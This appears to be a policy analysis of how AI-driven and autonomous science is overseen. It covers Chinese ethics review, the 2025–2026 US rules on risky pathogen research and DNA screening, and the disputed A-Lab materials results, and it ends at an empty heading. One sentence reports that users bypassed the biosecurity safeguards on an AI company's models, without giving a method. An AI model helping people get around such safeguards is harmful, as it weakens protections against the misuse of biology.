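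The ethics check depended on a signed form that nobody with authority verified in time. Several foreign scientists knew of He's plans or of the pregnancy, but none raised a public alarm. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* broke the news after finding the trial in a public registry. The provincial investigators also concluded that He had raised the money himself. A month later, Jane Qiu reported in *STAT* that trial documents listed the science ministry and two other public bodies as funders. Whichever account is right, a state should not be the only investigator of research it may have funded.

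China's party leaders approved a national science ethics committee in July 2019. A criminal-law amendment that took effect in March 2021 made implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. General rules on ethics review across the sciences took effect only in December 2023, five years after He Jiankui's announcement.

### Who reviews the work

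The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, applies to biotechnology research by anyone in China, including companies that take no public money. On paper, this closes a gap Sokhansanj and Arnold found in the US rules. The law sorts research into high, medium and low risk, and research at the two higher levels requires official approval or registration. Scientists who carry out prohibited research can lose the right to work in the field for ten years or for life.

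The 2023 ethics review measures require an institution to set up a committee if its work in fields such as medicine, the life sciences or AI raises sensitive ethical questions. The committee must include scientists, experts in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution, although the measures do not specify how many outsiders. A project needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present. NSFC's *Application Rules* for grants add some pressure through integrity and ethics requirements and duties for the host institution.

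Seven listed kinds of work need a second review by outside experts. They include creating new species that could seriously affect health or the environment, altering the genes of human embryos, and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where they could endanger people. The institution's committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion, and it must check on the project at least every six months.

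The category for autonomous systems might cover a robot laboratory that handles toxic chemicals, though it does not mention laboratories. It covers developing a system, not using one, so a laboratory whose software had been approved might not have to go back to the experts before each new series of experiments.

In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI ethics. They kept the two-stage structure and would let an institution pay an outside service centre to do the first review.

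| Check | Who reviews | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, experiments on highly dangerous pathogens | Health or agriculture officials, provincial level or higher | Their own government |
| Biosecurity Law, national advice | A committee of experts | The state coordination body that set it up |
| 2023 measures, first review | At least seven members, some from outside | The institution that appointed them |
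| 2023 measures, second review | At least five experts, none from the first committee | The local government or ministry that chose them |
| 2025 draft on AI, first review | The institution's committee or a service centre | The institution, or whoever runs the centre |
| 2025 draft on AI, second review | Outside experts | The authority that chose them |

### Retractions and the national audit

Outsiders rarely see the second review's decisions, so it is hard to judge how often it stops or changes a project. There is more evidence on research misconduct. Smriti Mallapaty reported in *Nature* in February 2024 that journals had issued more than 17,000 retraction notices since the start of 2021 for papers with Chinese co-authors. One publisher, Hindawi, issued about 8,200 of these in 2023. Many of its retracted papers showed signs of coming from paper mills, businesses that sell fake articles.

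These numbers suggest that checks inside universities missed fraud on a very large scale. They don't show that Chinese science in general is unreliable, because they partly reflect one publisher's clean-up and China publishes more papers than any other country.

The government reacted quickly once the scale was public. In November 2023 the education ministry ordered universities to list their retracted papers from the previous three years and investigate possible misconduct, with results due by 15 February 2024. Few governments could get every university in a large country to do that in under three months. But the universities were investigating their own staff, and an audit of retractions would miss any false paper that no journal had retracted.

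Targets may have caused some of the misconduct. Xinqu Zhang and Peng Wang of the University of Hong Kong interviewed scientists at three elite Chinese universities about the Double First-Class scheme, the government's drive to build world-class universities. Some described misconduct as a response to pressure from the scheme. The interviews can't establish how common this was. The Five-Year Plan will "moderately" expand the scheme.

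Evidence on the quality of AI-driven research is mixed. Goodrich cites a January 2026 study by researchers from Chicago and Beijing that found that heavy use of AI tools in the natural sciences led to less creative papers and fewer follow-on studies. Goodrich also cites a European Commission study that ranked China ahead of the United States and the EU in the volume, novelty and impact of AI-driven research. Both findings could be true, since the first study compares ways of working and the second compares countries. Neither shows whether other laboratories could reproduce the results of AI-driven research.

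### The case for central authority and the case against

Some of the best arguments for central control came from Chinese scholars after the He Jiankui scandal. In *Nature* in May 2019, Ruipeng Lei, Xiaomei Zhai and two other bioethicists called for an overhaul of ethics governance, with stronger regulation, registration and monitoring. China later introduced much of what they proposed. The government can also impose rules on private clinics and companies directly, without relying on grant terms.

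The planning system could also support oversight. The Five-Year Plan gives officials specific responsibility for binding targets, including some on security, while its targets for industrial development are only indicative. If the government made ethics review a binding duty, local officials might have as much reason to stop a dangerous project as to start one.

The main objection is that reviewers depend on the people promoting the work. A university committee reviews projects that bring the university money and prestige. A provincial science department may both fund AI research and choose the experts for its second review. A 2023 reorganisation put the national ethics committee under the Central Science and Technology Commission, which also leads NSFC. The second review is an improvement because it brings in people from outside the laboratory, but it is not independent, since the state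 both runs the programme and picks the reviewers.

Broad legal powers do not guarantee enforcement. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent who studies science governance in China, warned in March 2023 that the country's new rules on human research did not deal properly with private ventures.

Central authority seems most useful against a scientist or clinic acting alone, because the government loses little by stopping them. It is much less reassuring when the government badly wants the research. An official who halted a scientific agent with five breakthroughs due in two years would be delaying a national project and perhaps damaging their own career, so those projects most need critics outside the system.

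### The UK and the EU

The UK's AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025 and backed by up to £137 million, is a mild form of mission-oriented policy. It chooses priority fields, including engineering biology and materials science, and begins with a mission on drug discovery, but it does not set discovery quotas for local officials. On reproducibility, it relies mainly on better data and on metascience, the study of how research works. It creates no new safety reviewer, so existing law matters more. The UK has an advantage here because the Health and Safety Executive can stop dangerous laboratory work and does not run the AI programme. The government's 2024 guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, however, is voluntary.

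The EU's pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is even less directive. It began in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, and pools computing power, data and training for scientists who compete for support. Horizon Europe applicants declare ethical issues in their projects, and outside experts examine the serious ones, though the European Commission, which funds the research, also appoints the experts. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on generative AI hold researchers responsible for what the tools produce and ask them to disclose how they used the tools. Disclosure would help others reproduce the work, but the guidelines are not binding. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it will probably do little to regulate autonomous laboratories.

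## US screening of hazardous biology: rules withdrawn in 2025 and replaced in 2026

The United States rewrote its rules on hazardous biology in the same period that it launched the Genesis Mission. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for a class of dangerous experiments and ordered officials to replace two sets of rules, one for risky research and one for made-to-order DNA. Both replacements came out in 2026, long after their deadlines. They are stricter than the old rules in several respects, but they put almost no limits on designing organisms by computer and do not cover most privately funded work.

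### What the 2025 order stopped and what stayed in force

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen or toxin a new or stronger ability. The order suspended federal funding in the US for experiments of this kind that it classes as dangerous, such as those that help a virus spread, and ended federal funding for them in "countries of concern", such as China. It also required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write the replacement rules.

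The Biden administration's 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens was due to take effect the next day. Research institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14292 |
| 3 August 2025 | Replacement rules for synthetic DNA due |
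| 2 September 2025 | Replacement research policy due |
| 1 November 2025 | Strategy for privately funded research due |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump signs the Genesis Mission order |
| 20 July 2026 | Date on the new research policy |
| 22 July 2026 | DOE announces 278 Genesis projects |
| 28 July 2026 | White House releases the research policy |
| 5 November 2026 | White House issues the new DNA policy |

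The research policy was more than ten months late and the DNA policy fifteen, while DOE roughly met its Genesis deadlines. The same President set all these deadlines, so a presidential order alone evidently did not guarantee speed. Staffing may explain part of the difference. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that staff and budget cuts stalled important biosecurity work at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), although OSTP was responsible for both policies.

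Some protections continued in the meantime. The Federal Select Agent Program, backed by legal penalties, still controlled who could possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Biosafety committees still had to review work with engineered genetic material. The suspension also stopped the most worrying experiments, at least officially. Within two days, NIH said it would refuse new applications for such experiments, and on 18 June it gave institutions until the end of the month to search their existing projects for them (Elliott, 2025).

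The rules for borderline projects were less clear. NIH had withdrawn its instructions for the 2024 policy. The 2026 policy formally replaces policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017 as well, which suggests that they had not been rescinded, but in May 2025 the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether their categories would be kept.

The 2024 framework for synthetic DNA was in a similar position. Starting in April 2025, it required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the framework as in force until its replacement arrived. But Mehta and Hopkins point out that its standing was in question because Trump had withdrawn the Biden order that created it. A supplier could reasonably have wondered whether anyone would enforce it.

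### How the July policy works

The new research policy is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF). It denies federal money to any project that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of serious harm to society, for example to public health, farming or national security. The outcomes are:

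- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. A list is easy to apply, but it misses any agent that nobody has thought to add. That would be a particular weakness with AI-designed organisms, which may not resemble anything on the list. Judging a project by its possible outcome avoids this problem but requires someone to predict what an experiment will do.

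The policy has a second category for uncertain cases, potential DGOF, which covers work that experts would see as having more than a trivial chance of leading to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies can fund such work only after a national review has considered whether it would count as DGOF.

A project reaches that review in stages. Before applying for funding, the lead researcher decides whether the work meets either definition and signs an attestation, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If the researcher thinks the project may qualify, an institutional review entity of at least five experts helps write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the work, the researcher and the same entity write a full assessment and a plan to keep the project from becoming DGOF. A single national body reviews the assessment and plan and makes a recommendation,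 normally within 90 days, and the agency then decides whether to fund the work.

The policy calls this national body an "independent third-party review body", and it should be much more independent than the researcher's own institution. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations. The report would be an improvement, since GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that HHS does not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. But the funding agencies set up the body, officials can sit on it, and the policy gives it no power to overrule the agencies. According to Reason (2025), moving oversight outside the department that funds the research would take an act of Congress. One Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a separate board within the executive branch.

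Review inside the institution is weaker. Unlike a biosafety committee, the review entity does not have to include anyone from the local community, although the policy encourages it. The entity also helps write the assessment it might be expected to challenge.

Agency heads can request an expedited review, which takes 30 days or less, for emergencies or for work "critical to national security". They must consult OSTP's director and the President's national security adviser, and the potential benefits must exceed the risks. The ban on DGOF still applies. But the Mission, whose central system is called the American Science and Security Platform, could claim that a lot of biology is critical to national security. OSTP also coordinates the Mission across agencies, so it would advise on expedited reviews while having a stake in faster work.

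Compliance becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A researcher who signs a false attestation can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and an agency may treat one person's violation as the whole institution's. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The same penalties can apply whether the researcher hides the change or fails to notice it.

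Much of this system is not yet in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the implementation date, which fits the policy's 120-day deadline, 17 November, for agencies to send guidance to institutions. Other parts of the policy have different deadlines. The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to establish the national review body. They have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance and put the new terms into awards, and institutions have the same deadline to set up their review entities. The 2025 suspension continues until the agency guidance is out and the review mechanisms exist.

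### What a 25% audit can catch

The process is most vulnerable when a researcher signs a mistaken negative attestation, which states that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. The funding agency is supposed to check the attestation and may spot the mistake. After that, the main safeguard is a random audit by the national body, which may review up to 25% of negative attestations each year.

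Suppose the body audits the full 25%, chooses at random and recognises every wrong attestation it reads. It then has a 25% chance of catching any particular one. If a large pool contains five wrong attestations, the selections are practically independent, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. On average, though, the audit would catch only 1.25 of the five.

These assumptions are generous. The 25% audit rate is a ceiling, and because every proposal for federal life sciences money needs an attestation, one body would have to read an enormous amount to audit a quarter of the negative ones. If it audited only 5%, the chance of catching at least one of the five would fall to about 23%. If it audited the full 25% but its auditors recognised only half of the mistakes they saw, the chance would be about 49%.

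The policy also does not require the body to finish the audit before the experiments begin, so the audit may reveal a false attestation only after the work is over. It is probably most useful as a deterrent. A university that submits hundreds of proposals and could lose its funding over one of them has good reason to check what its staff sign. The threat of losing funding will help much less when an honest researcher has not realised where an experiment could lead.

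### The exception for computational design

The policy restricts in silico research, which is done purely by computation, less than laboratory work. The policy allows a computational project, even one that designs new kinds of biological agents, as long as no "entity of concern" takes part, meaning a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a risk. The rules apply when someone proposes to create or modify an agent based on the design.

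A university team could therefore use federal money to develop a model that designs altered viruses. If the team then applied to make one of those viruses, it would have to sign an attestation, and the project could go to the national body or fall under the ban.

There are reasonable grounds for drawing the line there. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical use, and that many designs may not be viable. Much of the same software helps people develop drugs and enzymes, so a broad ban on computation would badly damage harmless research.

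However, the safety of this exception depends on how well the rules cover the next step. A private laboratory that takes no federal money could work from a published design without anyone signing an attestation.

Autonomous laboratories make the line harder to apply, because software might choose a new variant and pass it to the robots within minutes, long after the researcher signed the attestation. The policy requires researchers to evaluate their work continuously, so the researcher would still be responsible, but might not be monitoring the work when the software makes that choice. The policy does not mention autonomous laboratories, but agencies could address them in their guidance, perhaps by requiring a person to approve each new kind of biological construct before the robots make it.

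For now, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy gives the group no other job, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body that will review how people use the technology. The new DNA rules place duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological design tools, so safeguards on those tools are largely up to the companies that make them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users, whom it described as working scientists, had got around the biosecurity safeguards on its models. It did not claim that they meant any harm.

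Another approach is to control the data that AI models learn from. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data governance as a separate part of prevention, alongside the governance of AI tools and DNA screening. One proposal is to restrict a narrow class of data about what makes dangerous pathogens more harmful and leave other biological data open. A model without the restricted data would probably be worse at designing a dangerous agent, and most biologists would hardly notice the restriction.

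The main drawback would be reduced reproducibility, because fewer outsiders could reanalyse results that depended on restricted data. Restrictions also do little about data that is already public, and someone would have to decide which data belong in the narrow class. The Genesis Platform would be a sensible place to try the idea, since DOE already has to vet the platform's users and control access to its datasets. Congress is considering S. 4069, a bill that would have NIST help make biological datasets ready for AI models. If it passes, someone should separate out the hazardous data before that work begins.

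### Screening orders for DNA

Turning a computer design into an organism generally requires DNA or RNA, so the companies that make these molecules to order are well placed to screen orders for hazards. Many began doing so voluntarily in the late 2000s. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the 2010 federal guidance was also voluntary, even for researchers with federal grants.

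On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, explains its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government will phase in these rules, which will take full effect in October 2027.

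The rules on benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could matter a great deal for automated research because a robot with access to one does not have to order DNA from an outside company. Under NSTM-6, the synthesizer must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

NIST will also set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and their screening systems with simulated attacks. Previously, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Testing by NIST is a much stronger check than the researcher's own attestation, on which the July policy relies. NIST also has no obvious reason to want a particular order to go through. But its duties depend on available funding. *The United States Issues New Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), a summary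 of coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is certain and thinks NIST has a lot to do in a short time. NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect some dangerous sequences designed by AI.

The long wait for NSTM-6 delayed the move to a stricter screening threshold. The 2024 framework began with a threshold of 200 nucleotides and was to lower it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy will reach 50 about a year later, although with independent testing and penalties to enforce it.

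Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but that some of its key wording was still vague. He also expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

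### Federal money as leverage

Both policies get their force from federal funding, and this is the best argument for state direction of hazardous research. The United States has no single law covering laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. Outside the Select Agent Program, a privately funded laboratory can mostly decide for itself how to screen its work. When the government funds the work, it can require an attestation, an outside review and DNA from a certified supplier. On this argument, a risky experiment is safer inside the Genesis Mission than at a start-up whose investors don't require such safeguards.

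Federal funding also gives the government leverage over research it does not fund. Under the July policy, an institution that takes federal life sciences money must evaluate all its life sciences research and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF every year. The government does not ban the privately funded work, but it does learn of it. The guidelines on engineered genetic material already reach privately funded work in a similar way. In August, NIH proposed replacing them with a broader policy, and the draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would also cover natural pathogens.

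Federal purchasing could lead DNA suppliers to screen orders from all their customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded institutions make up roughly three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. A supplier that wants their business has to build a screening system, and could then use it for other customers at little extra cost. Mehta and Hopkins think that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers too. That estimate assumes that the rules cover every supplier that sells in the United States, but NSTM-6 does not cover them all.

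The July policy also helps close the gaps between the Genesis funding agreements, at least for biology. It expressly covers researchers at government-owned, contractor-run laboratories, which include most DOE laboratories. Its award terms also apply to "other transactions", a flexible type of government agreement.

But the same leverage spreads the faults of a badly written rule across a whole field. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, told *Science* that the July policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thought its purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would hurt the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal,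 the society's chief strategy officer, would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and better training.

Scientists had complained that the 2025 order was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*. OSTP then kept the order's seven outcomes almost word for word and widened the definition to include work with "a substantial risk" of producing one. The critics seem right that a cautious university could drop useful research to avoid a penalty, especially when few other funders could replace the money. However, the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. The national body also has to write review criteria, and these criteria could settle many doubtful cases if researchers can see them.

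Funding conditions also do not cover research done without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The 2025 order gave OSTP until 1 November that year to produce a strategy for such research and propose any new laws it required. The July 2026 policy included only a promise that a working group would explore the options. Strict rules for grant recipients could push some hazardous projects toward private funding.

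An administration can also withdraw its own conditions, as Trump did in 2025 with a policy due to take effect the next day. A law would be harder to undo and could cover private laboratories. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026 to require DNA screening across the private sector. A House bill on the security of DNA synthesis followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and have the Commerce Department write binding rules for every supplier within a year.

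The industry largely favours mandatory screening. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting it in June, as did leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with firms that save money by not screening. Large suppliers can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that Congress could end up protecting the large suppliers from competition.

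The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. In the United States, both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

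## The A-Lab: can results from an autonomous laboratory be trusted and repeated?

The new biology rules try to stop dangerous work before it starts, but no comparable rule covers incorrect results, which an automated laboratory can produce very quickly. The best-documented example is the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. DOE paid for most of the research.

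*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* in November 2023, reported the A-Lab's best-known result. The laboratory made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, according to the paper. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported making 52 of those targets before. Other chemists soon objected. *Nature* eventually published a correction that cut the count to 36 out of 57 and explained that the materials were new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily to science.

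### How the A-Lab chose, made and identified its targets

The team started with the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. They looked for compounds that should be stable, or very nearly so, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals. They then excluded compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition found in a standard handbook or in recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air. The final targets were those whose ingredients were easy to get.

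For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried the slurry and baked it for four hours. They then ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the result to suggest a better recipe.

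The A-Lab used X-rays to judge whether a synthesis had worked. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. A neural network compared the measured pattern with simulated ones and identified the likely compounds. Another program then carried out Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

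Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program on eight patterns, rewarding it for reducing the mismatch. All eight came from samples of a single compound, lithium manganese oxide, which was a narrow basis for judging targets that together contained 33 elements.

### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised concerns about the A-Lab's results on social media. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to help with a fuller analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published that analysis as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, which examined 43 products, including two that the Berkeley team had finished by hand.

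In 36 of these products, the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample. (This is a different set from the 36 compounds in the later correction.) Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

- In 24 cases, the team claimed a new ordered compound without evidence of the order, although a disordered version was already known.
- In 18 cases, the fit was very poor and often missed large peaks.
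- In eight cases, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In three cases, the compound was already in the ICSD.

They concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its targets as predicted, and that other researchers had already reported all three. Their analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published images, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive. Their main point, which did not require perfect fits, was that an X-ray pattern is not evidence of a discovery if known materials explain it as well as a new one does.

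### How the mistake happens: a relative of Naples Yellow

One of the 41 compounds was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, Sn<sub>2</sub>Sb<sub>2</sub>Pb<sub>4</sub>O<sub>13</sub>. The predicted crystal is ordered, meaning that tin and antimony atoms each have their own fixed positions. In 1986, chemists reported Pb<sub>2</sub>SnSbO<sub>6.5</sub>, which contains the same elements in the same proportions but is disordered, with tin and antimony scattered at random over a single set of positions.

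X-rays scatter off electrons, and an antimony atom has only one more electron than a tin atom. Leeman and colleagues found that the calculated diffraction patterns were therefore almost identical when the two were swapped.

The mistake probably happened in four steps:

1. The Materials Project represents all its compounds as ordered, because disorder is hard to compute.
2. The ordered version was missing from the ICSD, so the selection process treated the target as unreported.
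3. The robots baked the right ingredients and probably made the 1986 material.
4. The software fitted the ordered model to the pattern and reported a success.

Every machine may have worked as designed, but no one checked whether a known material would also fit the pattern. When Leeman and colleagues did, they found that the 1986 compound and some tin oxide explained it well.

For some other compounds, X-rays could have shown whether the sample was ordered. The ordered form of one magnesium-nickel oxide should produce a peak near 21 degrees, and the sample had none. The ordered form of an oxide of magnesium, vanadium and copper should produce a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. A chemist looking for order would probably have started the scan lower.

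The distinction matters in practice because disorder can change how a material conducts electricity or responds to a magnet. An engineer who wanted the predicted compound for its properties might get a material that behaves quite differently.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's two leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that he also provided new evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. This evidence does not answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same ingredients.

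The formal correction took more than a year, judging by its 2025 publication number. In the *Author Correction*, the team reported re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand and said reviewers had checked the new analysis. The team confirmed 36 of 40 compounds and judged the other four inconclusive. It removed one more compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. *Nature* also changed the paper's title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

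| | Original paper | Corrected paper | Leeman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 | 58 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), plus 4 inconclusive | 3 (5%) |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 | not assessed |
| Recipes that produced the target | 37% | 30% | not assessed |
| Novelty | 52 targets thought to be unreported | new to the A-Lab's software | no new materials |

Much of the gap between 36 and 3 comes from how each side defines success. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues count it as a failure to make what the database predicted. They also thought many of the fits were too poor to prove anything, a problem the manual re-analysis was meant to address.

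The two sides are now much closer on novelty. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab failed to make nine of the other 13, for which the team found no earlier report. It seems to have done best with materials that chemists had already made in some form, which is unsurprising because it learned its recipes from their papers. Such a system can still be very useful, but its success rate on familiar materials is weak evidence of how often it will succeed with new ones.

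Corrections also spread unevenly. The copy of the corrected article in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a one-sentence summary crediting the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

### Repeating a procedure and repeating an error

Robots are good at doing the same thing many times and recording it. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, the A-Lab had an average fault rate of about 3.9% and lost about 0.5% of its samples to broken crucibles. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a more recent A-Lab dataset, includes automatic records of how each sample was made. Before collecting the data, the team put every automated sample-handling device through at least 25 test runs.

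But all the data in *The Precursor Genome* came from one laboratory, so consistent results cannot rule out a fault in the A-Lab's equipment. Repeating a sample of the reactions in a second laboratory would be a better test.

Repeating an experiment does not correct a mistaken interpretation. If the A-Lab made the lead-tin-antimony oxide ten more times, it would probably get the same pattern and misread it the same way. Most of the 24 cases of unproven order came from the same failure to consider disorder, so they were not 24 separate mistakes. A chemist could make that error too, but a colleague might spot it before the next sample. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, which left less time to catch an error before the lab repeated it.

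An error can also influence later experiments. The A-Lab kept a database of 88 reactions and used it to skip experiments whose results the software inferred instead. One entry records a reaction that forms a barium-zirconium-tin oxide, Ba<sub>2</sub>ZrSnO<sub>6</sub>. Leeman and colleagues interpreted the sample from that reaction as a mixture of leftover ingredients and known compounds, with only 21% being the disordered version of the target. If they are right, the software was planning experiments from a record that overstated what the reaction had produced.

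### Human experts in newer laboratories

A-Lab researchers now check the software's conclusions. *The Precursor Genome* contains 1,950 automated refinements from 1,351 scans. Researchers confirmed or rejected each proposed fit and redid the wrong ones by hand. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes a similar process for other A-Lab experiments. Its software, which *Dara* (2025) introduced, draws several possible explanations of a pattern from catalogues of known crystals and ranks them, and human experts then make the final identification.

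*What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) reports a similarly careful analysis of 240 syntheses, in which a diffraction specialist checked every result and compared it with alternative explanations. However, the target materials are confidential, so the paper shows only an example of the fits. Outsiders therefore could not re-examine those results as Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's.

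Experts are hard to replace because no score reliably identifies a good fit. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that the standard measure of mismatch can be low for a bad model and high for a good one, so crystallographers look at the plotted pattern before accepting a result. In *AutoXRD* (2026), a test of AI agents on this kind of analysis, one agent's model of a crystal had a high mismatch of 33.8%, but the model's dimensions matched the reference answer almost exactly.

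A second AI model from the same family graded that agent's work 19 out of 20. The grade seems fair, and the test also checked the result against a known answer. A laboratory looking for new materials has no such answer to check against, and two closely related models could easily miss the same mistake.

DOE's laboratories are still working out how much to automate. *Fantastic Scientific Agents* suggests using a fully autonomous version of its agent in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Autonomous Chemistry Laboratory, where immediate feedback would speed up experiments. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an AI system called AutoLabs turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a robot, but *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it still needs an expert in the loop.

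The confusion over disorder has also continued beyond the A-Lab dispute. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes it as a persistent problem for AI models that propose new materials. For example, Microsoft's MatterGen predicted a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the chemists who made it got a disordered form.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review that uses the corrected A-Lab figures, recommends checking ambiguous X-ray results with an independent second method. It also recommends that laboratories count attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed materials separately.

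### What an output target would reward

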